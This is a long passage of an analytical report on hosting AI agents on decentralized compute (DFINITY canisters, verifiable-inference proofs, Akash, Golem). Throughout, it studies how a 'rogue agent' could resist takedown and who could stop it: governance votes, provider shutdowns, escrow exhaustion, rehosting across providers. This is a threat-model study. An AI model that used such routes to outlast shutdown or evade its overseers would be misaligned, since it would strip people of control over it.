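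DFINITY also offers the LLM canister, a service that gives other canisters access to bigger models. It is mainly a queue, and the models run outside it. According to the launch post, *Introducing the LLM Canister*, a developer's canister sends a prompt to the LLM canister, which stores it. Separate machines called AI workers check the queue, get an answer from a model and send it back.

At launch, DFINITY managed both the canister and the workers, and the first version used an external provider to process the prompts. According to the launch post, DFINITY chose this design because it had studied running models inside canisters and concluded that, even with optimisations, the limit would be around 1 billion parameters. TriLM has since exceeded that limit, with almost four times as many parameters, but the "larger and more useful" models of 8 or 70 billion parameters are still too large to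 run inside canisters.

Later in *Introducing the LLM Canister*, a DFINITY employee identifies the provider as OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many model hosts, and says that the workers run outside the Internet Computer. The Internet Computer's official documentation, *AI inference*, instead says that inference runs "Onchain (ICP nodes)" with Llama 3.1 8B and allows answers of up to 1,000 tokens. DFINITY may have moved the model to the network's own machines since the employee's posts. But by the instruction law, an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than three hours to write 1,000 tokens in a canister. If the answers arrive at a usable speed, the nodes are not repeating the calculation under consensus, even if the model runs on the network's own machines.

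For an agent, this service resembles an ordinary API. DFINITY or any outside company that supplies the models can withdraw it. Developers can also run their own worker, but DFINITY's employee warns in *Introducing the LLM Canister* that the worker then becomes a single point of failure.

### Who can stop a canister

A canister normally has controllers, usually its developers, who can stop it, replace its code or delete it. They can also give up control, and then can no longer change or stop the program.

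The canister would still need money. It uses cycles for computation and memory, which people buy with the network's crypto token, ICP, and it stops working when its balance runs out. Other people can contribute cycles, and supporters of the Qwen demonstration donated enough to keep it running for several months.

Even a well-funded canister without controllers is subject to the network's governance. People who lock up ICP tokens can vote through the Network Nervous System on who may operate nodes, which nodes form each subnet and what software the nodes run. They can also vote to remove the code of any canister without its controllers' consent. On Ethereum this would take a hard fork, but the Internet Computer's nodes carry out the result of a successful vote automatically.

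It is hard to say how readily voters would use this power against a rogue agent. Someone would have to find the right canister and persuade a majority that it was dangerous, and the agent's program could be copied to a new canister in the meantime. Voters might also hesitate to set a precedent, since many people choose the network so that nobody can easily remove their programs. Still, this power makes a canister easier to take down than an Ethereum contract with no owner.

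The people who run the nodes are also easier to find than most of Ethereum's validators. According to a user in the forum discussion of the LLM canister, a third party audits the identity checks on node providers and independent reviewers verify them, though this description is not an official rule. The network itself runs no comparable check on customers, whom it identifies by a cryptographic key. An authority might therefore be able to identify the owners of the machines that run a canister while knowing little about the person behind it.

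No single owner can stop a canister by switching off a machine, because the rest of the subnet holds the same program, memory and model weights. But the network's consensus protocol needs more than two-thirds of a subnet's nodes, so a 13-node subnet stops if five go offline. Court orders against a handful of operators could therefore stop a canister, but they would also halt every other canister on the subnet until voters replaced the missing nodes.

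Node operators may also be able to see what a canister is doing. DFINITY acknowledges in its launch post for the LLM canister that the Internet Computer does not yet guarantee confidentiality. An agent that kept its passwords or API keys in a canister's memory would risk exposing them to the owners of all 13 machines.

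## Proof systems: checking on-chain what was computed elsewhere

In 2023, Conway and Yao's *opML is All You Need* invited readers to "Run a 13B ML Model on Ethereum". Based on the gas calculation, running a model with 13 billion parameters directly on Ethereum would take the network's entire capacity for almost six hours per token. Conway and Yao instead ran their models on an ordinary computer and used Ethereum to settle disputes about the answers. Cryptographic proofs, signatures from secure hardware, and random audits backed by money can also let a contract rely on work done elsewhere.

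### Optimistic checking

In optimistic machine learning (opML), a node runs the model on its own hardware and posts the answer to a contract. Other nodes then have a fixed time, called the challenge period, to run the same model and dispute the answer. If nobody disputes it, the contract accepts the answer, and no part of the model has run on Ethereum.

To make disputes possible, Conway and Yao compile the model for a virtual machine, a simple simulated computer whose instructions an Ethereum contract can also execute. After every instruction, a single hash identifies the exact contents of the machine's memory. The submitter and the challenger start from the same memory and end with different answers, so their runs must diverge at some instruction. They find it by bisection:

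1. The submitter posts the hash of the memory halfway through the run.
2. The challenger compares it with their own. If the two match, the error is in the second half of the run, and otherwise it is in the first half.
3. They repeat this on the half with the error until one instruction is left.
4. The contract executes that instruction and penalises whoever was wrong.

Each round halves the search, so a run of a trillion instructions takes 40 rounds.

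Conway and Yao tested this on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. On a local test network, inference in the virtual machine took less than a second and the whole dispute took less than a minute. On the main network, a dispute of 40 rounds with two messages each would take at least 16 minutes, at one message per 12-second block. The test shows that the procedure works, but it does not show that it works for large models, because a digit-recognition model is small enough to fit in a contract.

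Large models need a GPU or at least a fast processor, and the simulated computer can use neither at full speed. Conway and Yao therefore split the dispute into two phases. The parties first bisect over the model's main operations, such as matrix multiplications, which each party computes at full speed. They then translate only the disputed operation into virtual machine instructions and bisect again. This way, a dispute over a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 20 minutes on a PC without a GPU, on a local test network. Conway and Yao give no dispute time for the 13-billion-parameter model in their title.

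Honest nodes must get identical results, or they would dispute each other's work. opML avoids rounding differences by using fixed-point numbers and software libraries that round the same way on every machine.

The method also needs at least one honest node to check each answer, and that node needs the weights and the prompt. A commenter on the post pointed out that a dishonest node could keep its input secret by publishing only the hash, then wait for the challenge period to end. Conway and Yao agreed that everyone must have access to the input and the model, and suggested posting short inputs on Ethereum, which would make the agent's prompts public. Checking an answer also costs about as much as producing it, but a checker earns a reward only by finding an error, so the incentive to check falls as nodes become more honest.

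Conway and Yao expect a challenge period of less than 10 minutes. Optimistic rollups, which process Ethereum transactions off-chain and settle disputes in a similar way, typically wait seven days. Even 10 minutes is long for an agent, because waiting that long after each of 200 steps would add about 33 hours to a task.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the node that runs the model also produces a file proving that it computed the answer correctly, so no challenger has to repeat the work. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the file must prove that the output equals F(W, x, r), where F is the model's computation, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the server did not choose. The model's owner publishes a fingerprint of W in advance, so the server can't substitute a cheaper model. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof doesn't reveal private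 inputs such as the weights. Sable's proofs don't yet have this property, so Solberg intends them for open-weight models. A valid proof shows that a particular model produced the text, but not that the text is true or sensible.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how these proofs work in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The prover rewrites the model as equations between integers that wrap around at a large prime number. Most of the equations come from matrix multiplication, where each entry is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2<sup>n</sup> terms to n short rounds. In each round, the verifier issues a random challenge and the prover answers with a short formula. A prover with a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass every round. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds, so checking it takes little computation. For functions that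 are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

The prover has no such shortcut. It must go through all the terms and account for every intermediate value in the model. Solberg's proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, involves about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion table lookups. These don't fit in the machine's memory, so the prover works layer by layer and recomputes values instead of storing them. The arithmetic is also slower because proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

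In 2023, Conway and Yao cited a language model with 1 million parameters that took 80 minutes to prove. Proving has since become much faster. The table converts published results to tokens per second. The figure for FlashProve comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and Xia and colleagues collected the figures for zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Attestable. The developers used different settings and security levels, so only large differences are meaningful.

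| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU server | 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
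| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 110 |

Attestable's figure comes from its own blog, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the company has not released its code. Citing Anthropic's paper, Infobae also reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

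Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. Solberg's proof of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, 50 times as long as his own software takes to process the same tokens and about 90 times as long as a faster conventional engine. He puts the cost at 6.4 cents. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving.

Both systems have limits that matter for agents. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only the next token. Sable covers a whole reply and up to 16,384 tokens, but ran out of GPU memory at 32,000. It also proves an integer version of the model, whose top token choice differs from the original's at about 14% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, reports proofs for models served in the usual way, with floating-point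 numbers and random sampling, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

A laptop can easily check a proof of this kind, but the proof is too large and slow to check in an Ethereum contract. A FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes, so at 40 gas per byte, posting it takes about 750 million gas, or more than 12 full blocks. Sable's 134.8-mebibyte proof would fill 94 blocks. Checking either one takes about 20 seconds on a single processor core, much longer than a node can spend on a block. Older systems produce smaller proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and reported a 183-kilobyte proof, though it took 388 seconds to produce.

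One solution is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, much shorter proof that a verifier accepted the first. Solberg has built one component of this for Sable, but the rest is unfinished. He estimates that the first recursive layer would add about 10% to the work of proving. Until recursion works, someone outside the chain has to check these large proofs and report the result to the contract, which depends on that person or group being honest.

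### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that keeps a program's memory secret from the machine's owner. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes a program's code when it starts and signs the hash, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. A contract only has to check a few signatures, so attestation is much easier to use on-chain than a large inference proof.

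dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey posted as a personal note, names the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs as the practical way to do this for language models. It also describes a product from the company Tinfoil that ties a fingerprint of the weights to the signed hash, so the signature covers the model as well as the software.

The model runs on an ordinary GPU at close to normal speed, and the answer is usable almost immediately. But Xia and colleagues point out that the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected environment. This is a serious weakness in a GPU marketplace, where the provider physically holds the machine and may have a long time to attack it. A provider who extracted the key could sign false reports.

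Secure hardware can hide an agent's prompts and passwords from the provider, which is an important advantage over zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from the customer, but the machine that produces the proof still reads the prompt.

### Audits and forfeited earnings

In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose making cheating unprofitable instead of proving every answer correct. In their Open Inference Market, GPU owners, called workers, run models for pay. The market holds each payment for seven days. After a worker delivers an answer, a public random number determines whether an auditor reruns the job. A worker caught cheating loses all the payments still on hold.

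Cheating doesn't pay if

$$p \, d \, (B + E) \geq g$$

Here p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects a cheat, B any deposit, E the worker's held earnings and g the gain from cheating on one job. Suppose a worker who has paid no deposit does 2,000 jobs a day, so that 14,000 payments are on hold after a week. If audits detect 90% of cheats and cheating saves at most one payment per job, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough. That is about one audit every six days, and Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety. A busier worker has more money on hold, so a smaller share of jobs needs auditing and the number of audits per day stays the same. New workers have little money on hold, so auditors check almost all their early jobs. A new worker who does 2,000 jobs a day needs about 21 audits in the first week.

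Auditors also make mistakes, and an honest worker who is wrongly convicted loses everything on hold. If honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income this way, auditors who detect 90% of cheats can wrongly convict workers on at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they check. Lin and Zhang prove that a longer holding period can't compensate for a worse error rate, because it raises the penalty for honest and dishonest workers alike.

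Auditors can most easily keep error rates low when they use the same type of GPU as the worker and the computation involves no randomness. When the hardware differs, they can compare fingerprints that tolerate small rounding differences in the model's internal values. One such method, *TOPLOC*, made no errors in its developers' tests across several GPU types. Another, Activation-DiFR, which is listed by the research fellowship programme MATS, needs only two tokens of output to detect almost perfectly when a model's weights have been cut to 4 bits.

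The proposal has a larger problem when a contract acts on the answer. Lin and Zhang assume that a cheating worker gains only the computation it saves, though they acknowledge the gain could be larger. Their example network, BeeNet, pays owners $0.056 per million output tokens. If each job produces 1,000 tokens, the worker's 14,000 held payments are worth 78 cents. Losing 78 cents may deter someone from running a cheaper model to save electricity, but not from falsifying an answer that releases $1,000 from a wallet.

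### How the methods compare

| Method | Extra computation | Delay | Whom or what the customer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic checking | One rerun per checker, plus any dispute | Minutes to days | At least one honest checker with access to the model and the prompt |
| Cryptographic proof | About 40 to 95 times the inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens in Sable | The cryptography and the checking software |
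| Secure hardware | Little | Almost none | The chip's manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to its owner |
| Audits | About one rerun per worker every three days | None for the answer, seven days for the payment | The auditors, and whoever holds the payments |

Some researchers combine methods. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on Llama-2-70B. Existing networks often use weaker checks. In Bittensor, validators score the output of competing machines, a process that *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon et al., 2026) calls fundamentally subjective.

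Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies*, recommend matching the check to the value of the task, with proofs for valuable requests and methods that need less computation for routine ones. This suits an agent well, since most of its steps are reading and planning and only a few move money. But if a routine step returns a false answer, such as a made-up summary of an invoice, the agent can pay the wrong person even though the proof for the payment step is valid.

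### Verifiable and unstoppable

All four methods give a contract grounds to accept an answer, but none can force a provider to produce one. The provider can still switch off the GPU, even if every previous answer came with a valid proof. Secure hardware can prevent the owner from reading or altering the program, but not from cutting the power. When a worker abandons a job in the Open Inference Market, the market records the failure and applies a refund rule.

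Supporters of on-chain AI can reply that no single machine needs to be reliable. If a contract can check answers, it can pay any machine that supplies a correct one. When one provider drops out, another takes the next job, and the agent needs no lasting relationship with either. Verifiability therefore helps the agent resist takedown by letting it use strangers' machines interchangeably.

Eternal AI's *AI-Powered Ethereum* describes such a system. An agent's contract submits a prompt and a fee. A second contract assigns the prompt at random to several GPU nodes, whose owners have deposited the company's crypto token. The first node to return a valid answer earns the fee, and the others check it. The model's weights are stored on Filecoin and Arweave, two storage networks with many independent hosts.

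For this to work, any node must be able to take over from any other. The model must be open-weight, and enough nodes must have it loaded, because downloading and loading a large model takes time. Every node must also be able to reach the agent's notes. Eternal AI puts prompts on the chain, or on a storage network with only a hash on the chain, so that anyone can rerun them. An agent can't safely put a password or a wallet key in such a prompt. Encrypting the prompts would restrict the work to secure hardware, and so to fewer machines.

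The agent also needs a machine outside the chain to carry out decisions such as sending an email. A proof of inference shows that the model generated "send this email", but not that anyone sent it. The control program therefore needs its own replaceable hosts and its own way of checking their work.

Finally, the agent needs enough willing GPU owners and no intermediary who can turn it away. Lin and Zhang plan to reach that point in four stages. They place BeeNet at the first, where independent owners supply the GPUs but one operator assigns the jobs, judges the work and releases the payments. The network would survive the loss of any one operator only at the fourth stage, when several operators honour the same receipts and penalties.

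## Akash: renting a container from an independent provider

Akash is one of the best-known decentralized GPU marketplaces. A scheme like Eternal AI's would depend on this kind of market. Akash providers also rent out ordinary servers.

Customers rent space for containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so the same package works on any suitable machine. An agent's operator could put a language model in one container and the control program in another, without changing either to suit a blockchain.

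Akash's main developer is Overclock Labs, a San Francisco company, according to Blockworks' disclosure report *Akash Network*. Akash has its own blockchain, with its own validators and crypto token, AKT.

### From order to running container

The table follows one job from start to finish, as Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes it.

| Step | What happens | On the blockchain? |
|---|---|---|
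| Description | The customer writes a file listing the containers, the hardware they need and the highest acceptable price | No |
| Order | The customer posts the requirements with a deposit, and the order stays open for about five minutes | Yes |
| Bids | Providers offer prices at or below the maximum, usually within two minutes | Yes |
| Lease | The customer accepts a bid, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware | Yes |
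| Manifest | The customer sends the provider the full job description | Only a hash |
| Container | The provider downloads the software and runs it | No |
| Payment | The provider earns a fixed amount per block, about every six seconds | Yes |
| Closure | Either side ends the lease, or the deposit runs out | Yes |

Providers bid in a reverse auction, competing to offer the lowest price. Each provider's software monitors the blockchain for new orders and automatically bids on those its machines can fill. The customer can take the cheapest bid or choose by location, hardware or the provider's record.

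The deposit of at least about 5 ACT goes into escrow, an account that the blockchain's rules control. ACT is a prepaid credit worth about a dollar, which customers buy with a card or get by destroying AKT of equal value. For a GPU at $2.50 an hour, the provider receives about 0.4 cents from escrow per block, because an hour has 600 blocks. At that rate, the minimum deposit would last about two hours, and a 30-day month would cost $1,800. Smaller jobs cost much less. A talk at the SoCal Linux Expo (2026) put a typical payment at about $0.0004 per block, or 24 cents an hour.

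Because customers pay by the block, strangers can trade with little trust. When a lease closes early, the customer gets back whatever is left in escrow. If the customer's money runs out, the provider loses at most a few seconds of work.

Once the lease exists, the provider's software waits for the manifest. Akash Network's *Manifest Service* explains that the software closes the lease by default if no manifest arrives within five minutes, so that a customer who never sends one can't keep a machine reserved. The software also checks that the resources listed in the manifest don't exceed those in the lease. The container usually starts within a minute, but a large model takes longer because the machine must also download and load the weights.

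From then on, the job runs much as it would on any rented cloud server. One machine runs the program once, at close to full speed, on whatever GPU the provider owns. The Internet Computer's limits on instructions and memory don't apply, so the model can be as large as the rented hardware allows.

In return, the customer gives up the protection of replication. Akash's validators record the lease, but they don't run the container and can't tell whether it is working or its output is correct, so customers have to monitor their own jobs. If a provider stops responding for 24 hours, Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* advises closing the lease and starting again with another provider.

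### What the public and the provider can see

Orders, bids and leases are public. Anyone can look up which wallet address rents what hardware, from which provider and at what price.

The software that the customer runs is harder to see. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* calls the manifest a public document on the blockchain, but the more technical *Providers & Leases* says the customer sends it straight to the provider over an encrypted connection and the blockchain doesn't store it. The technical account is probably right, because the blockchain's record of a deployment has a field for the manifest's hash, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*. Someone looking for a rogue agent on Akash could therefore list every wallet that rents a powerful GPU, but would have to ask the providers what each one was running.

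The provider can see the manifest, which contains the program's settings and any passwords for downloading private containers. It also owns the machine whose memory holds everything else. An agent that kept its wallet key on that machine would be relying on the provider not to copy it.

Confidential computing, which relies on secure hardware, would reduce this risk. Akash's *2025 Year in Review*, by Javed, lists it as planned for March 2026, and Akash has since announced it on its blog. But it needs a GPU with a confidential mode, such as an H100. Much of what Akash's providers offer is gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which have no such mode.

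### Access with a wallet and access with an account

The Akash network doesn't check who its customers are. According to Akash Network's *Trusted Providers*, any customer with a valid key can use any provider that has enough capacity. What customers have to reveal depends on the software they use to reach the network. Akash Network's *Console Air Onboarding* and *Choosing Your Console* compare the two web applications that Akash offers.

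| | Akash Console | Console Air |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The company, as a website | The customer, on their own machine or server |
| Login | Email, Google or GitHub account | The customer's own wallet |
| Payment | Credit card | AKT, converted to ACT |
| Who controls the escrow | The company | The customer |

Akash Console used to serve both card and wallet users. In *Introducing Console Air*, Beauchamp announced that wallet users would have to leave the company's website by May 18, 2026. He attributes the change to product design, saying that people who pay by card don't want to see wallet prompts and wallet users want full control. The change also affects who can refuse a customer, because the company can block a wallet on its own website but not in open-source software that customers run themselves.

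Access has become stricter for people without a wallet. Until September 2025, anyone could try Akash without signing up and got $10 of credit with no time limit, though only some providers took part. Overclock Labs then opened the trial to all providers and raised the credit to $100, but began requiring a payment card and closing each trial job after 24 hours. Javed says the card is meant to filter out people with little intention of buying. Akash doesn't charge the card during the trial, but requiring one also works as a modest identity check. The credit may have changed again, because *Console Air Onboarding* puts it at $1.

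A wallet user needs AKT, which exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken sell, but doesn't need a card or an account with Akash. The exchange may know who owns the wallet, but the provider sees only its address.

Providers could vet customers themselves, since they don't have to bid. Akash Network explains in detail how customers can vet providers, including a setting that accepts only auditor-approved ones, but doesn't describe how providers can vet customers. The standard software bids based on hardware and price. A provider who wanted to know who the customer was would have to add that step, and would probably lose business to competitors who didn't.

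Javed describes an Akash roadmap built around AI agents as the main future buyers of computing. In April 2025, Akash released a server that lets agents deploy applications on the network through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

### How much Akash has to rent

The Akash network had more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025, and customers were using 60% of them on average, according to both Javed and the review.

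| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments created | 553,848 | 3,135,110 |
| New leases | 123,342 | 126,025 |
| Active deployments at year end | 4,294 | 1,330 |
| Customer spending | $1.38 million | $3.15 million |

Javed attributes the jump in new deployments and the fall in active ones to AI agents that rent computing for a short task and then release it. The lease figures don't support this, because even a short job needs a lease and new leases rose by only 2%. At most 4% of the deployments created in 2025 led to a lease, compared with up to 22% the year before. Most of the additional deployments therefore never ran on anyone's machine. Some may have come from a spam attack in March 2025, and others from automated tests or from customers who got no suitable bid.

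Spending is a better guide to the size of the market. At $2.50 an hour, a plausible 2025 price for a data-centre GPU, $3.15 million buys 1.26 million GPU-hours, or about 144 GPUs rented continuously for a year. That is enough to fill 18 standard eight-GPU servers. On the network's best day, in February 2025, revenue of just over $13,000 would have paid for about 217 GPUs for 24 hours.

The utilisation figure suggests a larger number of cheaper machines. If customers had rented 600 of 1,000 GPUs all year, they would have paid an average of 60 cents per GPU per hour. That is possible if most were gaming cards, or if the network reached 1,000 GPUs only late in the year. Some of the $3.15 million also paid for jobs that used no GPU. The number of data-centre GPUs in continuous use was therefore probably well below 144.

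The same budget buys less GPU time in 2026. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had doubled since February and the price of the older H100 had risen 63% in one month. Higher prices may draw more owners into the market, but they also give owners of good hardware more buyers to choose from outside Akash.

*Akash Network*, an undated review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an attempt to rent a single H200. Neither an H200 nor an H100 was available. The reviewers then asked for several other GPUs, including an RTX 4090, and waited a few hours without getting a bid on the 4090. They wrote of "a supposed 64 active providers" and concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads".

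This was one attempt by one team, and it may have failed for an ordinary reason. According to Akash Network, an order may get no bids because its maximum price is too low or because it is restricted to audited providers, and the review doesn't give the order's settings. Still, a network with 40% of its GPUs idle should be able to offer an experienced buyer a GPU within a few hours. The test and the company's average can both be accurate if the idle GPUs are mostly older models, or if supply varies widely from week to week.

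Nanos and colleagues wrote that Akash could quickly earn a better rating by offering modern GPUs and fixing security problems. Akash has worked on both. Javed reports that, besides confidential computing, the network supports Blackwell chips, and that some providers have begun to add them. Customers can't tell from either change how many of these GPUs are free on a given day.

### Homenode and AkashML

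Akash is also trying to add GPUs in private homes to its network. In February 2026, it announced early access to Homenode, an operating system that turns a computer with an RTX 4090 or 5090 into a provider (Akash, 2026). Becoming a provider used to take several servers and some expertise, whereas Homenode needs one machine and a USB stick.

Homenode could add many small owners, and a market with thousands of them would be harder to shut down than one with a few dozen. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each. But homes are less dependable hosts than data centres. Owners can install Homenode alongside their normal operating system, so an owner may restart the machine to play a game and end the customer's job. Very large models need many GPUs with fast connections between them, which separate homes can't provide.

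AkashML, which started in November 2025, lets customers use a model without managing a container. They choose an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek V3, and use it through an API that runs on Akash's GPUs. Javed puts the price at $2 to $4 per million tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Since these are different models, it would be fairer to compare AkashML's prices with what other hosts charge for the same open-weight models.

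The GPUs belong to independent owners, but AkashML is a single gateway that can refuse requests or close an account. Using AkashML therefore gives up most of Akash's resistance to takedowns.

### Who can stop a job

The provider has the most direct control. According to Akash Network, a provider can close a lease at any time but rarely does, and the customer gets the unused deposit back. A provider can also switch off the machine. The management software for providers has a function for ending "problem leases", and Javed lists content moderation tools among its planned features. These tools are meant to help providers comply with the DMCA, the US copyright law under which hosts remove material after a complaint. They would act on one provider's machines, so a customer removed by one provider could still place an order with another.

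When a lease closes, the blockchain also closes the order and pauses that part of the deployment. To move the job, the customer has to post a new order, accept a bid and send the manifest again. If suitable bids arrive at the usual speed, a small container can be running elsewhere within about three minutes. Files on the old machine are lost unless the customer kept copies, and the new provider must be able to download the container from where it is stored, usually a website that a company runs.

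An agent whose only copy was on the old machine can't do any of this, because nothing is left running to place the order. Akash Network recommends that customers who need high reliability rent from several providers at once and prepare for one to fail. This at least doubles the bill and depends on spare capacity. SemiAnalysis's unanswered request for a 4090 suggests a replacement GPU may be hard to find when the agent needs one.

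The job also ends when the escrow account is empty. The blockchain closes the lease automatically, and the provider stops the container at once. Since October 2025, several people have been able to pay into one deployment's escrow, so supporters could keep an agent's container running without controlling it. Somebody who freezes or seizes an agent's money only has to wait for the deposit to run out. That takes two hours with the minimum deposit and a GPU that costs $2.50 an hour, but it could take 90 days if the customer paid that far in advance.

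Overclock Labs can also stop the job if the customer uses Console, which the company runs. According to Akash Network's *API Reference*, Console creates the lease for the customer and sends the manifest to the provider. The company also manages the escrow, and it automatically closes trial jobs after 24 hours. Customers who use their own wallets don't face this risk. When the company removed wallet access from its website in May 2026, Beauchamp wrote that these customers' leases would keep running and that only the interface had changed.

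Akash's validators control the marketplace as a whole. During the spam attack of March 2025, the core team and the validators changed the cost of transactions within hours. Javed credits this speed to a system for modular updates, but Akash introduced that system in October, seven months after the attack. The validators must have coordinated by other means, which suggests that a fairly small group can change the network's rules quickly when its members agree.

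Raising transaction costs affects every customer. AKT holders can also vote on upgrades to the network's software, and an upgrade could in principle block a particular wallet from posting orders or paying into escrow. It couldn't directly stop a container running on a provider's machine. For that, the provider would have to shut it down, or the customer's existing deposit would have to run out.

Overclock Labs has much influence over such decisions but can't make them alone. Blockworks reports that the company maintains the code and owns the trademarks and web domains. Two of its executives also sit on the five-member board of the foundation that funds Akash's community programmes. A court could order the company to close accounts on Console or AkashML. To stop a wallet user's job, a court would have to issue an order against the provider. The provider's address is public on the blockchain,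 but its legal identity may be harder to establish.

### The move to Solana

Akash plans to give up its own blockchain. In November 2026, Akash (2026) announced that its marketplace would migrate to Solana.

Akash's reasons for wanting to move to a larger blockchain are mostly financial. To keep its own blockchain secure, Akash needs people to lock up large amounts of AKT to guarantee that validators behave honestly. Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security*, the December 2025 document that invited proposals from other blockchains, argues that this money could support the marketplace instead. Running a blockchain for a single application also takes up developers' time. On a larger blockchain, Akash would pay for security according to how much it used.

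Akash's blockchain handles orders, bids, leases and payments, while providers run the containers on their own machines. After the move, Solana will take over the record-keeping, and the containers will stay on the providers' machines. Solana's limits on computation don't matter much here, because no model has to run on it. A provider will still be able to close a lease or unplug a machine.

The change does affect who could interfere with the marketplace's rules. Akash's validators currently run a network used only for the marketplace, and they can agree to raise fees or install new software. Solana's validators serve many applications and are unlikely to change the whole blockchain because of one Akash customer. But the developers of a Solana program can keep a key that lets them replace its code. If Overclock Labs or a committee holds such a key for the marketplace, it could block a wallet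 without asking any validator. If nobody holds one, the marketplace's rules will be harder to change than they are today, even for its own developers.

An agent that nobody maintained might not survive the move to Solana. If it were built only for the old blockchain, it could not rent a new machine after the old marketplace closed, because it would need new software to place orders on Solana.

### Akash Forwards

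Customers can't currently be sure that Akash will have a GPU for them next month. Akash Forwards, a planned market in future GPU time, is meant to solve this by letting a buyer and a provider agree on a price in advance for capacity delivered later. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) describes the contracts as designed for physical delivery, so the buyer gets GPU time rather than a cash payment based on its price.

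A forward contract requires more trust than an ordinary lease, which either side can end after one block at almost no loss. Both sides have to keep their promise for weeks or months. If GPU prices double, the provider has a strong incentive to sell the same hours to someone else, and if prices fall, the buyer has a reason to back out of the contract.

Large deposits could serve the same purpose without identifying anyone, but they would tie up money that buyers and providers need for hardware and rent. If Akash keeps certification after the pilot, anonymous users will still be able to rent whatever GPUs are available for the next few hours at the market price, while customers willing to be certified can reserve capacity months ahead.

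## Golem and Render: from batch jobs and rendering to AI work

Akash's customers rent something close to an ordinary server that can run a program for months. Golem and Render began with batch jobs, which take a fixed input, run to the end and return a result. Golem ran general calculations, while Render turned 3D scenes into images. Both now sell GPU time for AI. But Golem's rules still suit calculations better than agents, and Render had to open a separate service for customers who want to run their own programs.

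### Requestors and providers on Golem

Golem Factory, a company in Zug, Switzerland, develops Golem. According to Golem Network, the project raised money through crowdfunding in 2016, launched its first version on Ethereum in 2018 and released a new core protocol in 2021.

Golem's customers, called requestors, run its software on their own computers and describe the job they want done. The software then looks for a provider with a suitable offer. The description can be as short as the name of an image, a file that contains a program and everything it needs. According to Golem Network's *Release notes*, the job runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This protects the provider's files, but the job is still exposed to the provider, who owns the memory in which it runs.

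Customers have to build the image themselves. In *RATIO1*, Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025) count this as a weakness, along with the lack of ready-made templates for AI models. They are promoting a competing network, but the criticism is fair, because someone who only wants answers from a language model has much more to set up on Golem than with an ordinary API.

Requestors pay in GLM, Golem's crypto token, and since 2021 they have been able to pay on Polygon, a blockchain with lower fees than Ethereum. Golem takes no commission. A provider's offer includes its wallet address and the rates that the software uses to calculate the bill. A sample offer from 2021 in Golem Network's documentation gives the requestor 240 seconds to accept each debit note, or running bill. A requestor could accept a bill and then not pay it, so a provider takes more risk than on Akash, where the customer's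 money is in escrow before the job starts. In August 2024, Golem added deposits, which let an end user pay for a service that a separate requestor operates.

The requestor's computer stays involved while the job runs. A rented server normally has its own internet address, so the renter can reach it from anywhere. On Golem, jobs on different machines can join a private virtual network, and the requestor's application connects to them through Golem's software on the requestor's own computer, as Golem Network's *Golem VPN networking concept* explains. If that computer goes offline, the job may still be running, but the requestor loses the connection to it.

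### Approved addresses

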